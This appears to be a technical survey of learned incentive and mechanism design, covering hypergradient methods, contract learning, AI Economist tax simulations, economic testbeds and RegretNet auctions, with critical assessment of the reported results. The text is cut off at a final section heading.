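A hypergradient is the slope of the designer's objective once participants have fully adapted. With x for the rules, y*(x) for the participants' final behaviour and f for the designer's objective:

dF/dx = ∂f/∂x + (dy*/dx) × ∂f/∂y

The difficult part is dy*/dx. At a best response, the slope of a participant's payoff is zero, and it must still be zero after the rules change slightly and the participant adapts. This requirement gives:

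dy*/dx = −H_y⁻¹ H_x

H_y measures how that slope changes with behaviour, and H_x measures how it changes with the rules. In the labour tax example, the slope is (1 − t)w − l, so H_y = −1 and H_x = −10. Labour therefore changes at a rate of −10 with respect to the tax rate t, and the designer gets the correct revenue slope of −20 however slowly the worker learns.

For neural networks, H_y is a huge matrix. Niu, Wang and Ziani (2025), in *Finding a Multiple Follower Stackelberg Equilibrium*, avoid it with a penalty. The designer chooses the participants' behaviour as well as the rules, but pays λ times whatever each participant would lose by behaving that way. For the labour tax, this means maximising:

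twl − (λ/2)[l − (1 − t)w]²

At a 60 per cent tax, the best choice of l is 4 + 6/λ, and the slope with respect to the tax is −20 + 60/λ. A large λ gives nearly the right slope without second derivatives. But with λ = 2, the slope is +10, so the designer moves the tax in the wrong direction.

Niu and colleagues prove that the method converges for smooth objectives with bounded slopes, provided the game among participants is strongly monotone. Strong monotonicity ensures that the participants have exactly one equilibrium and that it moves only slightly when the rules do. A game in which drivers could all keep left or all keep right isn't strongly monotone, because it has two equilibria. The proof's bound on computation grows slightly faster than k²/ε⁶, for k participants and an error tolerance of ε, so halving the tolerance multiplies the bound by at least 64. The method finds a stationary point,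 where the slope is almost zero, but a very different set of rules might be better.

Participants trained by RL often violate these conditions because several policies can tie for best. *Incentive Design for Multi-Agent Systems* assumes that participants break these ties in the designer's favour. *Bilevel reinforcement learning via the development of hyper-gradient without lower-level convexity* (2024) extends hypergradients to participants whose learning problem isn't convex, and gives payment contracts as an application.

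Another way to remove ties is to add entropy regularisation to the participants' rewards. Each set of rules then has one best policy, which chooses action b with probability proportional to exp(Q(b)/κ). Here Q(b) is the action's long-term value to the participant, and κ sets the amount of randomness. *Sample-Efficient Hypergradient Estimation for Decentralized Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning* (2026) expresses the effect of changing behaviour as a covariance. For a single decision, with L(b) for the designer's payoff, it is:

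(1/κ) Cov[L(b), dQ(b)/dx]

Suppose the participant is equally likely to choose either of two actions, κ is 1, and the designer earns 10 from the first action and nothing from the second. Each unit of subsidy for the first action raises that action's Q by one, so the covariance is 2.5. The designer's expected earnings therefore rise at first by 2.5 per unit of subsidy, before subtracting the subsidy's cost. The designer gains from making an action more attractive if it earns more from that action than from the participant's average choice.

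Knowing how participants respond does not always lead to a better score. *Contextual Bilevel Reinforcement Learning for Incentive Alignment* (2024) compares a hypergradient method with black-box search in a simulated economy that has an income tax and a separate sales tax on each of three goods. Both methods reached about the same welfare. The hypergradient method set a low tax on the good households liked most and a higher one on the good they liked least, while the black-box search did not distinguish between goods.

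### When participants' goals are hidden

These hypergradient methods need the participants' reward functions, which a designer rarely has outside a simulator. In *Reward-Estimated Hypergradient for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Black-Box Follower*, Kusaka, Kudo and colleagues (2026) infer the rewards from behaviour instead.

Behaviour in one environment doesn't identify a participant's reward function. Suppose a participant got a bonus for entering a room and lost an equivalent amount on leaving. Its best route would stay the same, so a designer watching the route couldn't tell whether the bonus existed. Inferring the wrong reward function matters when the designer changes how actions lead from room to room, because the two functions can then predict different responses. Kusaka and colleagues use those changes to correct the estimate. After each change, the designer observes the same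 participant in a new environment, and combining the estimates removes the ambiguity.

The proof requires environments that vary enough, a participant that always responds optimally, and a reward that is a weighted sum of known features. The designer also needs a simulator or a model of how the environment works.

In one small test, the designer received a reward of 1 whenever the participant moved from state 0 to state 1. The participant wanted to continue to state 2, but the designer could force it back to state 0, with a penalty of 1 for the participant. A designer that ignored the participant's response learned to force it back every time, and the participant began to avoid state 1. A designer that used the inferred rewards learned to let the participant continue, as did one that knew the true rewards.

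Real participants may still be learning what they want. *When the Agent Learns Too* (Dogan, Shen and Aswani, 2023) studies a designer that sees only which option such an agent chooses. Suppose the agent picks A when A carries a bonus of 2 and B carries none. If that choice was right for the agent, B is worth at most 2 more to it than A without the bonus. Each choice adds an inequality like this, and a linear program finds the values that minimize the total violation of these inequalities. The designer mostly offers the incentives that look best under these estimates, and sometimes tries others.

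Dogan and colleagues prove that the designer's average loss relative to a designer that knows all the expected rewards approaches zero. The proof holds for any learning algorithm that satisfies a bound on how often the agent chooses wrongly. But it assumes that the agent does not try to learn the designer's strategy, so it doesn't cover an agent that deliberately chooses badly to attract larger bonuses.

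### Paying for outcomes

Sometimes the designer can't see actions, only their results. An employer may see whether a project succeeded but not how hard anyone worked. In *Principal-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Ivanov, Dütting and colleagues (2024) train a designer to offer contracts, which promise a non-negative payment for each possible outcome.

In the illustrative example, a good outcome is worth about 1.56 to the designer. Effort costs the agent 0.8 and raises the chance of a good outcome from 10 to 90 per cent. A bonus of b for a good outcome makes effort worthwhile if 0.9b − 0.8 is at least 0.1b, so the bonus must be at least 1. With a bonus of 1, the designer earns 0.5 on average, compared with 0.16 if it offers nothing.

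Suppose there are two rounds. A designer that can reconsider before the second round will offer the bonus of 1 again, whatever happened in the first, because it earns 0.5 by doing so, which is more than 0.16. The agent expects this, so it also needs the full bonus in the first round, and the designer earns 1.0 in total. This is a subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which each side's plan remains its best choice from every point in the game.

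A designer that can commit does better by promising a second-round bonus only after a good first outcome. The second round is then worth 0.1 to the agent, so a first-round bonus of 0.9 is enough. The designer earns 0.59 in the first round and about 0.466 in the second, or 1.056 in total. But after a bad first outcome, it must withhold the second bonus and earn 0.16 instead of the 0.5 it could have had.

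Ivanov and colleagues aim for subgame-perfect play because it excludes threats the designer would not want to carry out. It also suits RL, since each side solves an ordinary learning problem while the other's policy stays fixed. They prove that alternating between the two problems reaches a subgame-perfect equilibrium in at most T + 1 iterations for a game of T steps, if each solution is exact. A designer whose promises are binding, such as a government bound by statute, would give up some of its payoff by using this method.

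The researchers also tested contracts in the Coin Game, where two agents collect coins on a grid. A coin of an agent's own colour is worth 1 to it and any other coin 0.2, so the group does best if each agent leaves the other's coins alone. The designer learned to recommend actions and pay agents for following them. Welfare matched that of fully cooperative agents, and payments came to just over 30 per cent of that welfare. New agents trained from scratch under these contracts followed the recommendations in roughly 80 to 90 per cent of states and achieved similar welfare. Paying out the same share of welfare by a fixed formula worked much worse. However, the designer had access during training to the agents' estimates of what each action was worth.

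### Payments that shrink over time

If participants are stuck in a bad equilibrium, the designer may need to pay only until they reach a better one. *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium* (Zhang, Farina and colleagues, 2023) shows how to do this without knowing the participants' learning algorithms, provided they are no-regret learners.

Suppose two firms choose between an old and a new technical standard. Each earns 1 if both choose the new one. A firm that keeps the old standard earns 0.5 whatever the other does, and a firm that switches alone earns nothing. If both use the old standard, neither wants to switch first. The designer promises a firm that switches a small bonus α if the other switches too, and 1 + α if it doesn't. A firm that switches now earns 1 + α either way, so both learn to switch. Once they have, the designer pays each firm only α.

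The promise makes the target action at least α better than any other, so a participant with average regret r can choose another action in at most a fraction r/α of rounds. A larger bonus lowers this limit but is itself more expensive. Zhang and colleagues balance the two effects by setting α in proportion to the square root of average regret. Under standard learning algorithms, the average payment then shrinks in proportion to T^(−1/4) over T rounds, so halving it takes 16 times as many rounds.

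Total payments still grow, and Zhang and colleagues prove that no fixed budget is enough for every game. Participants could stay in the bad equilibrium and leave it only in rounds when the designer pays more than half a unit. A budget of B covers fewer than 2B such rounds. After those rounds, the participants can stay in the bad equilibrium and still have low enough regret to count as no-regret learners.

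Zhang and colleagues assume that the designer knows everyone's payoffs and a bound on their regret. *Learning and Steering in Incomplete-Information Games* (Yorulmaz and Başar, 2026) drops the assumption about payoffs. Its designer knows the possible moves and its own objective, but sees only one outcome per round. The designer uses payments to estimate how strongly participants prefer one action to another, calculates which equilibrium is best for itself, and steers them there. The average payment shrinks roughly in proportion to T^(−1/8), where T is the number of rounds, so halving it takes about 256 times as many rounds.

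Their proof also assumes that participants learn separately in each context, a label that the designer attaches to a round. Participants must therefore start afresh when the designer introduces a new label. Software could do this, but people would probably carry over what they had learned during the designer's earlier tests.

### What each method must know

A company that trains its own agents can read their parameters, while a platform usually sees only what its users do. The methods therefore suit different designers:

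| Method | What the designer needs | What it assumes about participants |
|---|---|---|
| LIO and MetaGrad | Policy parameters and gradients, or models fitted to behaviour | They learn by gradient updates |
| Niu and colleagues | Slopes of every participant's objective | They have a single, stable equilibrium |
| Kusaka and colleagues | Observed behaviour, relevant features, and a simulator or model | They respond optimally, with rewards linear in the features |
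| Dogan and colleagues | Past incentives and choices | They choose wrongly only at a bounded rate |
| Ivanov and colleagues | Participants' value estimates during training | They best-respond to the contracts |
| Zhang and colleagues | Participants' payoffs and a bound on their regret | They are no-regret learners |
| Yorulmaz and Başar | The possible moves and one outcome per round | They are no-regret learners within each context |

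## What have learned tax policies achieved in simulated economies?

The tax designer in the AI Economist has little of the inside knowledge that most of the methods above require. It observes workers' assets, incomes and trading prices, but not their skills. Zheng and colleagues tested whether it could learn good taxes by trial and error in a simulated economy called Gather-Trade-Build, and compared its taxes with those from a well-known economic formula.

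### The Gather-Trade-Build economy

Four or ten workers move around a grid and collect wood and stone. One unit of each makes a house, which earns its builder 10 to 30 coins, depending on skill. Workers can also trade wood and stone by posting offers at prices from 0 to 10 coins. Moving, gathering, trading and building all require labour.

Workers differ in building skill and in where they start, and they learn to specialise without being told to. In the 2020 version of Zheng and colleagues' work, the four workers could earn 11.3, 13.3, 16.5 or 22.2 coins per house. Without taxes, the two least skilled typically stopped building and sold materials to the others.

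Each of the ten tax years lasts 100 steps, and the designer sets the seven bracket rates in increments of five percentage points. The bracket boundaries copy those of the 2018 US federal income tax, with one coin for every $1,000, so the lowest bracket ends at 9.7 coins and the highest begins at 510.3. Each rate applies only to the part of a worker's income that falls inside its bracket. At the end of each year, the program collects the tax and divides it equally among all the workers. Workers can't hide income, but they can shift it between years.

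A worker's utility rises with coins and falls with labour:

u = (C^(1−η) − 1)/(1 − η) − L

Here C is the worker's coins after tax, L is the total labour so far, and η sets how quickly extra coins lose their value. With η at 0.5, a worker who has 4 coins would do as much labour for 5 more as a worker who has 100 coins would do for 21 more.

The designer pursues one of two objectives. One is productivity, the total number of coins, multiplied by equality:

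equality = 1 − [N/(N − 1)] × Gini

N is the number of workers. The Gini index is a standard measure of inequality, based on the average gap between pairs of people. Equality is 1 if everyone has the same and 0 if one worker has everything. Suppose four workers earn 10, 10, 20 and 60 coins. Their Gini index is 0.4, so equality is about 0.47 and the score is 47. A flat tax of 50 per cent, with the revenue shared equally, halves every income gap and raises equality to 0.73. Even if everyone then earns a fifth less, the score rises to about 59.

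The other objective, which Zheng and colleagues call utilitarian, is an average of the workers' utilities with more weight on the poor. A worker with 10 coins counts six times as much as one with 60. This objective also subtracts the workers' labour, which equality times productivity does not include.

### The Saez formula

The main rival is a formula that the economist Emmanuel Saez published in 2001. It describes a one-step economy, in which the government sets taxes once and everyone then decides once how much to work. The best tax rate on an extra coin earned at income z is:

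τ(z) = [1 − G(z)] / [1 − G(z) + α(z)e(z)]

Suppose the government slightly raises the tax rate in a narrow band of incomes around z. Everyone who earns more than z pays a little extra, but the rate on their last coin stays the same, so they have no new reason to work less. G(z) is the value the government places on a coin held by these people, relative to a coin shared among the whole population. If G(z) is 0.4, taking a coin from them and sharing it out brings a net gain of 0.6, which is the term 1 − G(z).

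People inside the band now keep less of each extra coin, so they earn less and pay less tax. The elasticity e(z) measures this response as the percentage by which income rises when the share people keep after tax rises by 1 per cent. In the labour-tax example, income is (1 − t)w², so the elasticity is 1.

The remaining term, α(z), is z times the density of people at that income, divided by the fraction who earn more. It is large when many people have incomes in the band, where the tax discourages work, and few earn more and pay the extra tax. With G(z) at 0.4, α(z) at 1.5 and an elasticity of 1, the best rate is 0.6/2.1, or 29 per cent.

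A government can calculate G(z) and α(z) from income statistics and its own priorities. The elasticity is harder to determine because it has to be estimated from how people react to different taxes.

### Results in a simple economy and a complex one

Zheng and colleagues first tried their method in an economy that meets the Saez formula's assumptions. A hundred workers with different hourly wages each choose once how many hours to work, and nobody's best choice depends on what the others do. The learned tax schedule closely matched the Saez schedule, with no statistically significant difference in welfare. No tax and a version of the US schedule both gave much worse results. This is good evidence that the training can find a known answer, though in a far easier problem than Gather-Trade-Build.

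In Gather-Trade-Build, where no formula gives the best tax, the learned taxes did better than the Saez taxes:

| Version | Workers | Objective | Gain over the Saez tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 4 | Equality × productivity | 16% |
| 2022 | 4 | Equality × productivity | 12% |
| 2022 | 4 | Utilitarian | 8% |
| 2022 | 10 | Equality × productivity | 8.6% |
| 2022 | 10 | Utilitarian | 2% |

The 2020 version also compares the learned tax with no tax. Equality was 47 per cent higher under the learned tax and productivity was 11 per cent lower, so the product of the two was about 31 per cent higher. Trade explains part of the learned tax's advantage over the Saez tax. The most skilled worker bought more materials from the others under the learned tax, which raised their incomes before any redistribution. Under the Saez tax, it gathered more of its own materials and earned less from building.

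The 2022 paper adds four maps with ten workers, where water cuts some workers off from the wood. The learned tax produced the highest average welfare on every map under both objectives, though in one case its lead over the US schedule was not statistically significant.

### How strong was the comparison?

These gains depend on how well the Saez formula performs, which depends on the elasticity. In 2020, the researchers estimated it by regression on the 30,000 most recent incomes and tax rates. For the later paper, they trained workers under a range of flat taxes and compared total incomes, which gave an elasticity of about 0.87. They also tried many values in the formula and trained workers to convergence under each resulting tax. Welfare was highest with an elasticity of about 3. In the numerical example above, raising the elasticity from 0.87 to 3 cuts the best rate from 31 to 12 per cent.

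The formula assumes that one person's response to a tax does not affect anyone else's income, but in Gather-Trade-Build it does. When the tax on incomes between 204 and 510 coins rises, the most skilled worker buys less wood and stone. Prices and sales fall, and the two least skilled workers lose income, even though they earn far too little to pay that rate.

Suppose a higher rate raises another 8 coins from the builder, and redistribution gives 2 of them to each of four workers. If the builder also spends 3 coins less on materials from each of the others, each of them ends up a coin poorer. This loss doesn't show up in the regression on total income, because coins that one worker pays another cancel out in the total. An elasticity of 3 overstates how much people react to their own tax rates, but it also makes the formula give lower tax rates, which partly makes up for the missing effect.

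A poorly chosen elasticity weakens the Saez tax and makes the learned tax look better. Zheng and colleagues had adopted the tuned value by August 2021, and the learned tax's gain on equality times productivity fell from 16 per cent in 2020 to 12 per cent in the 2022 paper. The stronger baseline may account for some of that fall. But the researchers also trained for more than twice as long and changed how they assigned starting positions, so the baseline's effect can't be isolated by comparing the two figures.

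Even with a tuned elasticity, the Saez formula is at a disadvantage when policies are scored on equality times productivity, because it maximises a weighted sum of utilities. The US schedule often scored higher than Saez on this measure, especially with ten workers, so a learned policy's gain over Saez can overstate its gain over the best simple alternative. The utilitarian objective gives a fairer comparison, and under it the learned policy's advantage over Saez shrinks from 8 per cent with four workers to 2 per cent with ten.

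The simulation caps workers' skill, so it has fewer very high incomes than the Pareto distribution, a standard model of top incomes. As a result, the Saez formula produces tax rates that fall as income rises, whereas with a true Pareto distribution they would rise. The results therefore don't show how a learned tax would compare with a Saez tax designed for a real country. Even within the simulator, the best seven fixed rates found by direct search would be a stricter baseline, since comparing against them would show how much the designer gains by changing rates from year to year.

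### Tax schedules that are hard to explain

With four workers, the learned designer sets its highest tax rates on income between 39 and 160 coins and its lowest on the neighbouring ranges, from 9 to 39 and from 160 to 510. The schedule is therefore neither progressive, with rates that rise with income, nor regressive. Under this schedule, the less skilled workers earn 9 per cent more from trading than under the other taxes, and the most skilled worker transfers 46 per cent more to the rest.

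The low tax rate between 160 and 510 makes some sense because it encourages the best builder to keep buying from the others. But no similar explanation covers the whole schedule, and the learned schedules differ between simulated economies. Zheng and colleagues write that it is "not possible to provide an intuitive explanation" of them because the environments are so complex. They see the schedules' peculiarities as a sign that the method adapts to each economy.

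Training with different random seeds in the same economy produced similar schedules, so the odd shape is unlikely to be a chance result of one run. However, all the runs used the same curriculum, and a different one might have produced different schedules. Rawat criticises this line of research for not testing whether the result depends on how training starts. The survey calls the AI Economist's gains "suggestive rather than decisive", partly because the simulator limited how the workers could respond.

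Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that people may find such taxes harder to understand than simpler ones. They also say their conclusions are "not meant to be applied in the real world", because the simulation leaves out many of the choices and costs that real people face. *Building a Foundation for Data-Driven, Interpretable, and Robust Policy Design* (2021), a follow-up on government policy during the COVID-19 pandemic, likewise describes the work as a proof of concept and declines to endorse the learned policies for actual policymaking.

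### Larger economies

Later simulators replaced wood and stone with wages, savings and government debt. TaxAI, which uses US data, can simulate up to 10,000 households. Mi, Zhao and colleagues (2024) used it in *Learning Macroeconomic Policies based on Microfoundations* to train a tax designer to maximise economic growth. Tracking how every household affects every other would take too much computation, so their method treats the households as one population and learns from the distribution of their situations and choices.

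Training alternates between households learning towards a best response to a fixed government policy and the government adjusting that policy. In the test with 100 households, exploitability, a measure of how far behaviour is from equilibrium, was 0.002 with this alternation and 3.161 without it. The researchers therefore had better evidence than Zheng and colleagues that the participants had adapted to the rules.

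The economic results are much harder to believe. The simulator stops after 300 years, or earlier if the economy collapses:

| Tax policy | GDP per person, 100 households | Years survived | GDP per person, 1,000 households | Years survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tax | 137,000 | 1.1 | 141,000 | 1 |
| US federal tax | 488 billion | 290 | 141,000 | 1 |
| Saez tax | 2.34 trillion | 300 | 635 billion | 101 |
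| AI Economist | 126,000 | 1 | not reported | not reported |
| AI Economist, pretrained on real data | 4.24 trillion | 300 | not reported | not reported |
| Mi and colleagues | 9.59 trillion | 300 | 11.0 trillion | 300 |

With 100 households, the new method produced about four times the GDP per person of the Saez tax, but also much more inequality (an income Gini of 0.52, compared with 0.21). However, the figures in the table differ by a factor of more than 80 million. Under US taxes, the simulated economy lasts 290 years with 100 households and one year with 1,000. The real US economy has not collapsed under such taxes, so these results are more reason to doubt the simulator than the taxes, and a fourfold gain in the simulator is weak evidence about any real economy.

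### Pensions and several governments at once

*EconGym* (Mi, Yang and colleagues, 2025), by a partly overlapping team, provides a broader set of simulations. Researchers can combine 11 types of participant, including workers, retirees, banks, monopolies and pension authorities, and can control each with RL, a large language model, an economic formula or historical data. The paper lists 25 example tasks, from taxing inheritance to controlling inflation.

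In one test, a pension authority set the retirement age, contributions and the growth of pensions for an ageing population of 1,000. Under RL, the pension fund lasted 165 years, nearly 100 years longer than under a policy based on real data, with retirement at 67. Under a language model, people had higher utility, but the fund ran out sooner than under RL. In tests with fixed retirement ages, retirement at 70 instead of 60 kept the fund going for 15 more years but lowered people's utility.

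The households in these experiments imitate decisions from a 2022 survey of US household finances (a method called behaviour cloning) instead of learning. A simulated household may save more when it becomes richer, but it does not work out a new plan when the retirement age changes, so Lucas's objection applies in full.

Mi and colleagues also compared 33 combinations of methods for a tax authority, a pension authority and a central bank. In some combinations, the central bank followed the Taylor rule, a standard formula that sets interest rates from inflation and output. In some, the pension authority followed an International Monetary Fund (IMF) rule for adjusting retirement. PPO and DDPG in the table are RL algorithms. The two rows with PPO in every role are separate entries in the paper's full results.

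| Taxes | Pensions | Central bank | Years survived | GDP (billions) | Welfare (millions) | Gini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real data | Real data | Real data | 78 | 24.1 | 1.22 | 0.39 |
| Saez | IMF rule | Taylor rule | 84 | 18.4 | 1.26 | 0.47 |
| Saez | DDPG | Language model | 78 | 30.6 | 1.17 | 0.32 |
| Saez | DDPG | DDPG | 79 | 26.3 | 1.19 | 0.33 |
| Saez | DDPG | Taylor rule | 82 | 11.0 | 0.98 | 0.51 |
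| DDPG | DDPG | DDPG | 2 | 0.4 | −0.10 | 0.00 |
| PPO | PPO | PPO | 5 | 1.5 | −0.09 | 0.37 |
| PPO | PPO | PPO | 54 | 11.8 | 1.00 | 0.51 |
| Language model | Language model | Language model | 7 | 2.0 | 0.08 | 0.68 |

The combination of a Saez tax, DDPG and a language model had the highest GDP, and the lowest inequality of any economy that survived more than two years. However, people worked 17 per cent more under it than under the real policies, and welfare was slightly lower. When the Taylor rule replaced the language model, GDP was almost two thirds lower. The researchers conclude that combinations of AI and economic formulas consistently do best, but these results are too mixed to support "consistently".

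It is also unclear how reliable individual rows are. The two economies with PPO in every role survived for 5 and 54 years, and the paper's shorter summary includes only the 5-year result. In two other pairs of setups, changing the central bank's method left every reported number unchanged. Mi and colleagues describe EconGym as a testbed that is not ready for real deployment because there is too little public data on how people respond to government policies.

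*Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Group Tax Game* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) has several governments compete as tax designers. Each government taxes its own households and sets a tax on capital, which can move to other groups. At full mobility, a government whose capital tax is five percentage points above the average loses 5 per cent of its capital in a year. Training starts with almost no movement between groups and gradually increases it.

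With two governments, the new method raised GDP by 4.1 per cent compared with IPPO, a standard RL method in which each agent learns independently. It lowered income inequality by 5.0 per cent and wealth inequality by 4.9 per cent, but household consumption fell by 4.8 per cent. Two other RL methods came within 1 per cent of its GDP. With five governments, the new method had the lowest inequality and the highest consumption of the four methods, but the lowest GDP. Guo and colleagues compared it only with other RL methods, so their results show progress in training but not whether the learned taxes are better than a Saez tax or an existing tax system.

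### Setting interest rates

Central banks face a similar problem, but their main tool is an interest rate. Rawat describes 2024 work by Natascha Hinterlang and Alina Tänzer, who fitted models to US data from 1987 to 2007 and trained a simulated central bank in them. The bank was trained to minimise a loss that grew as the economy moved away from its targets. A simple learned rule reduced this loss by more than 35 per cent compared with Taylor-style rules and with the interest rates the Federal Reserve actually set. A more flexible rule reduced it by 43 per cent.

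Lucas's objection applies to these fitted models too. As a partial check, Hinterlang and Tänzer tested the learned rules in eleven other economic models. Inflation and output varied less under the learned rules than under the Taylor-style rules. Few of the tax studies include a comparable test in models built by other researchers.

Khundadze and Semmler (2025) trained a designer to manage inflation, output and debt in a model of the eurozone with a northern and a southern region. According to Rawat, the designer matched or outperformed a standard control method on average, and it coped better with shocks that affected the two regions differently.

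More complex learning methods don't always help. Wang, Feinstein and Chen (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Monetary Policy Under Macroeconomic Uncertainty*, compared nine RL methods with the Taylor rule and other simple baselines. Basic Q-learning, which keeps a table of how well each interest-rate change has worked in each situation, performed best, ahead of deep neural networks and the traditional rules. Its average score was −615 ± 310, so the exact ranking is uncertain.

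## How are auctions learned, and how far can bidders still gain by lying?

Auctions are a better testing ground for learned rules than simulated economies, because in some cases theory gives the exact revenue the best rules would bring. Myerson's 1981 result covers the sale of a single item. For several items, researchers have exact answers only in special cases, and since 2017 they have trained neural networks to find good auctions for the other cases.

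### Why several items are harder than one

Myerson's solution converts each bidder's value v into a virtual value:

φ(v) = v − [1 − F(v)]/f(v)

Here F(v) is the probability that the bidder's value is below v, and f(v) is the density of values at v. Letting a bidder with value v win lowers the price that the same bidder would pay if their value were higher. The virtual value φ(v) is the seller's gain from letting the bidder win, after subtracting this loss. The item goes to the bidder with the highest virtual value, if it is positive, and the winner pays the lowest bid that would still have won. When values are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, φ(v) is 2v − 1, and the best auction is a second-price auction with a minimum price of 0.5. With two bidders, it raises about 0.417 on average, compared with 0.333 without the minimum.

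The formula requires each bidder's private information to be a single number. With two items, a bidder can overstate one value while understating the other, and which lies would benefit the bidder depends on the rules the designer is still trying to choose.

Even with only two items and one bidder, a seller may earn the most by offering each item alone and the pair at a discount. Suppose the bidder's value for each item is drawn independently and uniformly from the range 0 to 1. Selling the items only separately earns an expected 0.5, at the best price of 0.5 each. Selling them only as a pair earns 0.544, at the best price of about 0.82. The optimum, which Manelli and Vincent found in 2006, charges about 0.67 for either item alone and 0.86 for both, and earns 0.549.

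Nobody has derived the optimum for these values with two bidders. *Duality for Optimal Multi-Item, Multi-Bidder Auction Design* (Jiang, Parkes and Wang, 2026) reports that the only exact strategyproof solution for several bidders and several items is Andrew Yao's from 2017, which covers two items that can each have only two possible values.

Conitzer and Sandholm's linear programs grow too fast to fill the gap. *Optimal Auctions through Deep Learning* (Dütting, Feng and colleagues, 2017) reports a test with two bidders, three items and only five possible values per item. The program had about 100,000 variables and four million constraints, and took 69 hours to solve. For values between the five grid points, the resulting auction sometimes charged bidders more than their items were worth to them.

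### How RegretNet represents an auction

Dütting and colleagues proposed RegretNet instead. It consists of two neural networks, and both receive all the bids. The allocation network outputs zᵢⱼ, the probability that bidder i gets item j. For each item, these probabilities and the probability that nobody gets it add up to 1, so the auction never sells an item twice. The payment network outputs a fraction qᵢ between 0 and 1 for each bidder, who pays:

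pᵢ = qᵢ × (zᵢ₁bᵢ₁ + … + zᵢₘbᵢₘ)

Here bᵢⱼ is bidder i's bid for item j, and m is the number of items. The sum in brackets is the expected value of what the bidder receives, measured by their own bids. An honest bidder therefore never pays more than that expected value, and has no reason to stay out of the auction.

If the program trained these networks only to raise revenue from honest bids, they would learn to set every qᵢ to 1, which for a single item is a first-price auction. In the textbook case with two bidders, that auction would raise two thirds of the highest possible value on average if both bid honestly, but only one third once they halve their bids. Training therefore needs a measure of how much bidders could gain by lying.

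### Misreport regret

Misreport regret is the most a bidder could gain by lying while the other bids stay fixed:

rgtᵢ = E[max over v′ᵢ of uᵢ(vᵢ; v′ᵢ, v₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(vᵢ; vᵢ, v₋ᵢ)]

The term uᵢ(vᵢ; v′ᵢ, v₋ᵢ) is the payoff of a bidder with true value vᵢ who reports v′ᵢ, and E is an average over everyone's possible values.

Anna values the bicycle at 8 and faces a bid of 5. In a first-price auction, an honest bid of 8 gains her nothing and a bid just above 5 gains her almost 3, so her regret is 3. In a second-price auction, her regret is 0 because no bid gains her more than an honest one. Averaged over all pairs of values between 0 and 1, regret in the first-price auction is one sixth per bidder. If every combination of values can occur, an auction with zero average regret is strategyproof.

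RegretNet's training looks for the networks that minimise:

−revenue + Σᵢ λᵢ rgtᵢ + (ρ/2)(Σᵢ rgtᵢ)²

This is the augmented Lagrangian method. Each λᵢ is the weight on bidder i's regret, and the program regularly raises it by ρ times the remaining regret. Ignoring the last term, a change that adds 0.02 to revenue and 0.01 to regret improves the objective when λ is 1, but not when λ is 3. Training therefore concentrates on revenue at first and on removing regret later.

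To estimate the regret, the program has to find each bidder's most profitable lie. It starts from a false report and repeatedly adjusts it in the direction that raises the bidder's payoff. In training, it makes 25 adjustments before each update of the networks. In testing, it tries 1,000 random starting points, makes 2,000 adjustments from each, and keeps the most profitable lie it finds.

Unlike the workers in the tax simulations, who had to learn how to behave under each set of rules, RegretNet's bidders don't learn from one auction to the next. The program draws their true values, has them all bid honestly, and checks whether any one of them could have done better by lying. Because the rules are constrained to make honest bidding the best choice, the program needs no model of how bidders learn, and it avoids the instability of training both sides together. But the search for lies is itself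 an optimisation within the larger one, and if it misses the best lie, bidders can gain more by lying than the check shows.

Regret also measures only what a bidder could gain by lying alone. A second-price auction has zero regret, but Anna would still save 5 if Ben agreed to bid nothing. Zero regret doesn't determine how bidders will behave when they learn over many auctions, although Tacchetti and colleagues describe a simulation in which learning bidders colluded less often under second-price than first-price rules.

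### Known optima and new records

Dütting and colleagues first tested RegretNet on five sales of two items to one bidder, for which economists had already derived the best auction. In every case, its measured regret was below 0.001:

| What the bidder wants | Range of values | Optimal revenue | RegretNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both items | 0 to 1 each | 0.550 | 0.554 |
| Both items | 4 to 16 and 4 to 7 | 9.781 | 9.734 |
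| Both items | Together at most 1 | 0.388 | 0.392 |
| Either item, but not both | 0 to 1 each | 0.384 | 0.384 |
| Either item, but not both | 2 to 3 each | 2.137 | 2.137 |

The learned rules for who gets what also closely resembled the optimal ones. No strategyproof auction can earn more than the optimum, so the two results that exceeded it must be due to the small regret that remained.

RegretNet then raised more revenue than earlier auctions in settings where the optimum was unknown. With two bidders and two items valued between 0 and 1, it raised 0.878, compared with 0.862 for the best auction from earlier computer searches. In two sales where a pair of items could be worth more or less than their separate values combined, it raised 2.871 and 4.270, compared with 2.765 and 4.209 in earlier results. With five bidders and ten items, it raised more than selling each item in its own Myerson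 auction or selling all ten as one lot. Training took less than 13 hours.

A revenue record set by an auction with some regret isn't quite comparable with one set by a strategyproof auction. Dütting and colleagues answer that regret added only about 0.7 per cent to revenue in the first of the five sales above, while the gain over the old two-bidder record was about 2 per cent. A strategyproof auction has now matched the 0.878, so their argument held up for that record.

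### What a finite sample can guarantee

RegretNet learns from a sample of possible values, so low regret might be true only of that sample. Dütting and colleagues prove a limit on the difference. Suppose no set of items is worth more than 1 to anyone, and the sample contains L sets of bidders' values. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every auction that the networks can represent satisfies:

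true regret ≤ regret on the sample + 2Δ + C√(log(1/δ)/L)

Both regrets are averages over the bidders, and C is a constant. Δ allows for the flexibility of the networks. Up to another constant, it is at most:

√(R(d_a + d_p) log(LW max{K, mn})/L)

R is the number of hidden layers, K is the number of units in each, d_a and d_p are the numbers of parameters in the allocation and payment networks, W is a limit on the total size of those parameters, n is the number of bidders, and m is the number of items. A similar bound limits how far true revenue can fall short of revenue on the sample. Bigger networks need more data, and four times as much data roughly halves the possible error.

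The bound is too loose to guarantee low regret in the auctions above. The networks for one bidder and two items had two hidden layers of 100 units, or about 21,000 parameters, and learned from 640,000 sets of values. Even with W and the unstated constant both set to 1, 2Δ comes to about 2.2, while regret on this scale can't exceed 1. The low regret in tests on 10,000 fresh sets of values is better evidence.

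The bound also assumes that the program finds the best lie in every sampled case. Dütting and colleagues prove another bound for a program that tries Q random lies per case. This bound includes an extra error that shrinks roughly in proportion to Q^(−1/D), where D is the number of values each bidder reports. If each bidder reports one value for each of ten items, halving this error takes about 1,000 times as many lies.

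### Lies that the search missed

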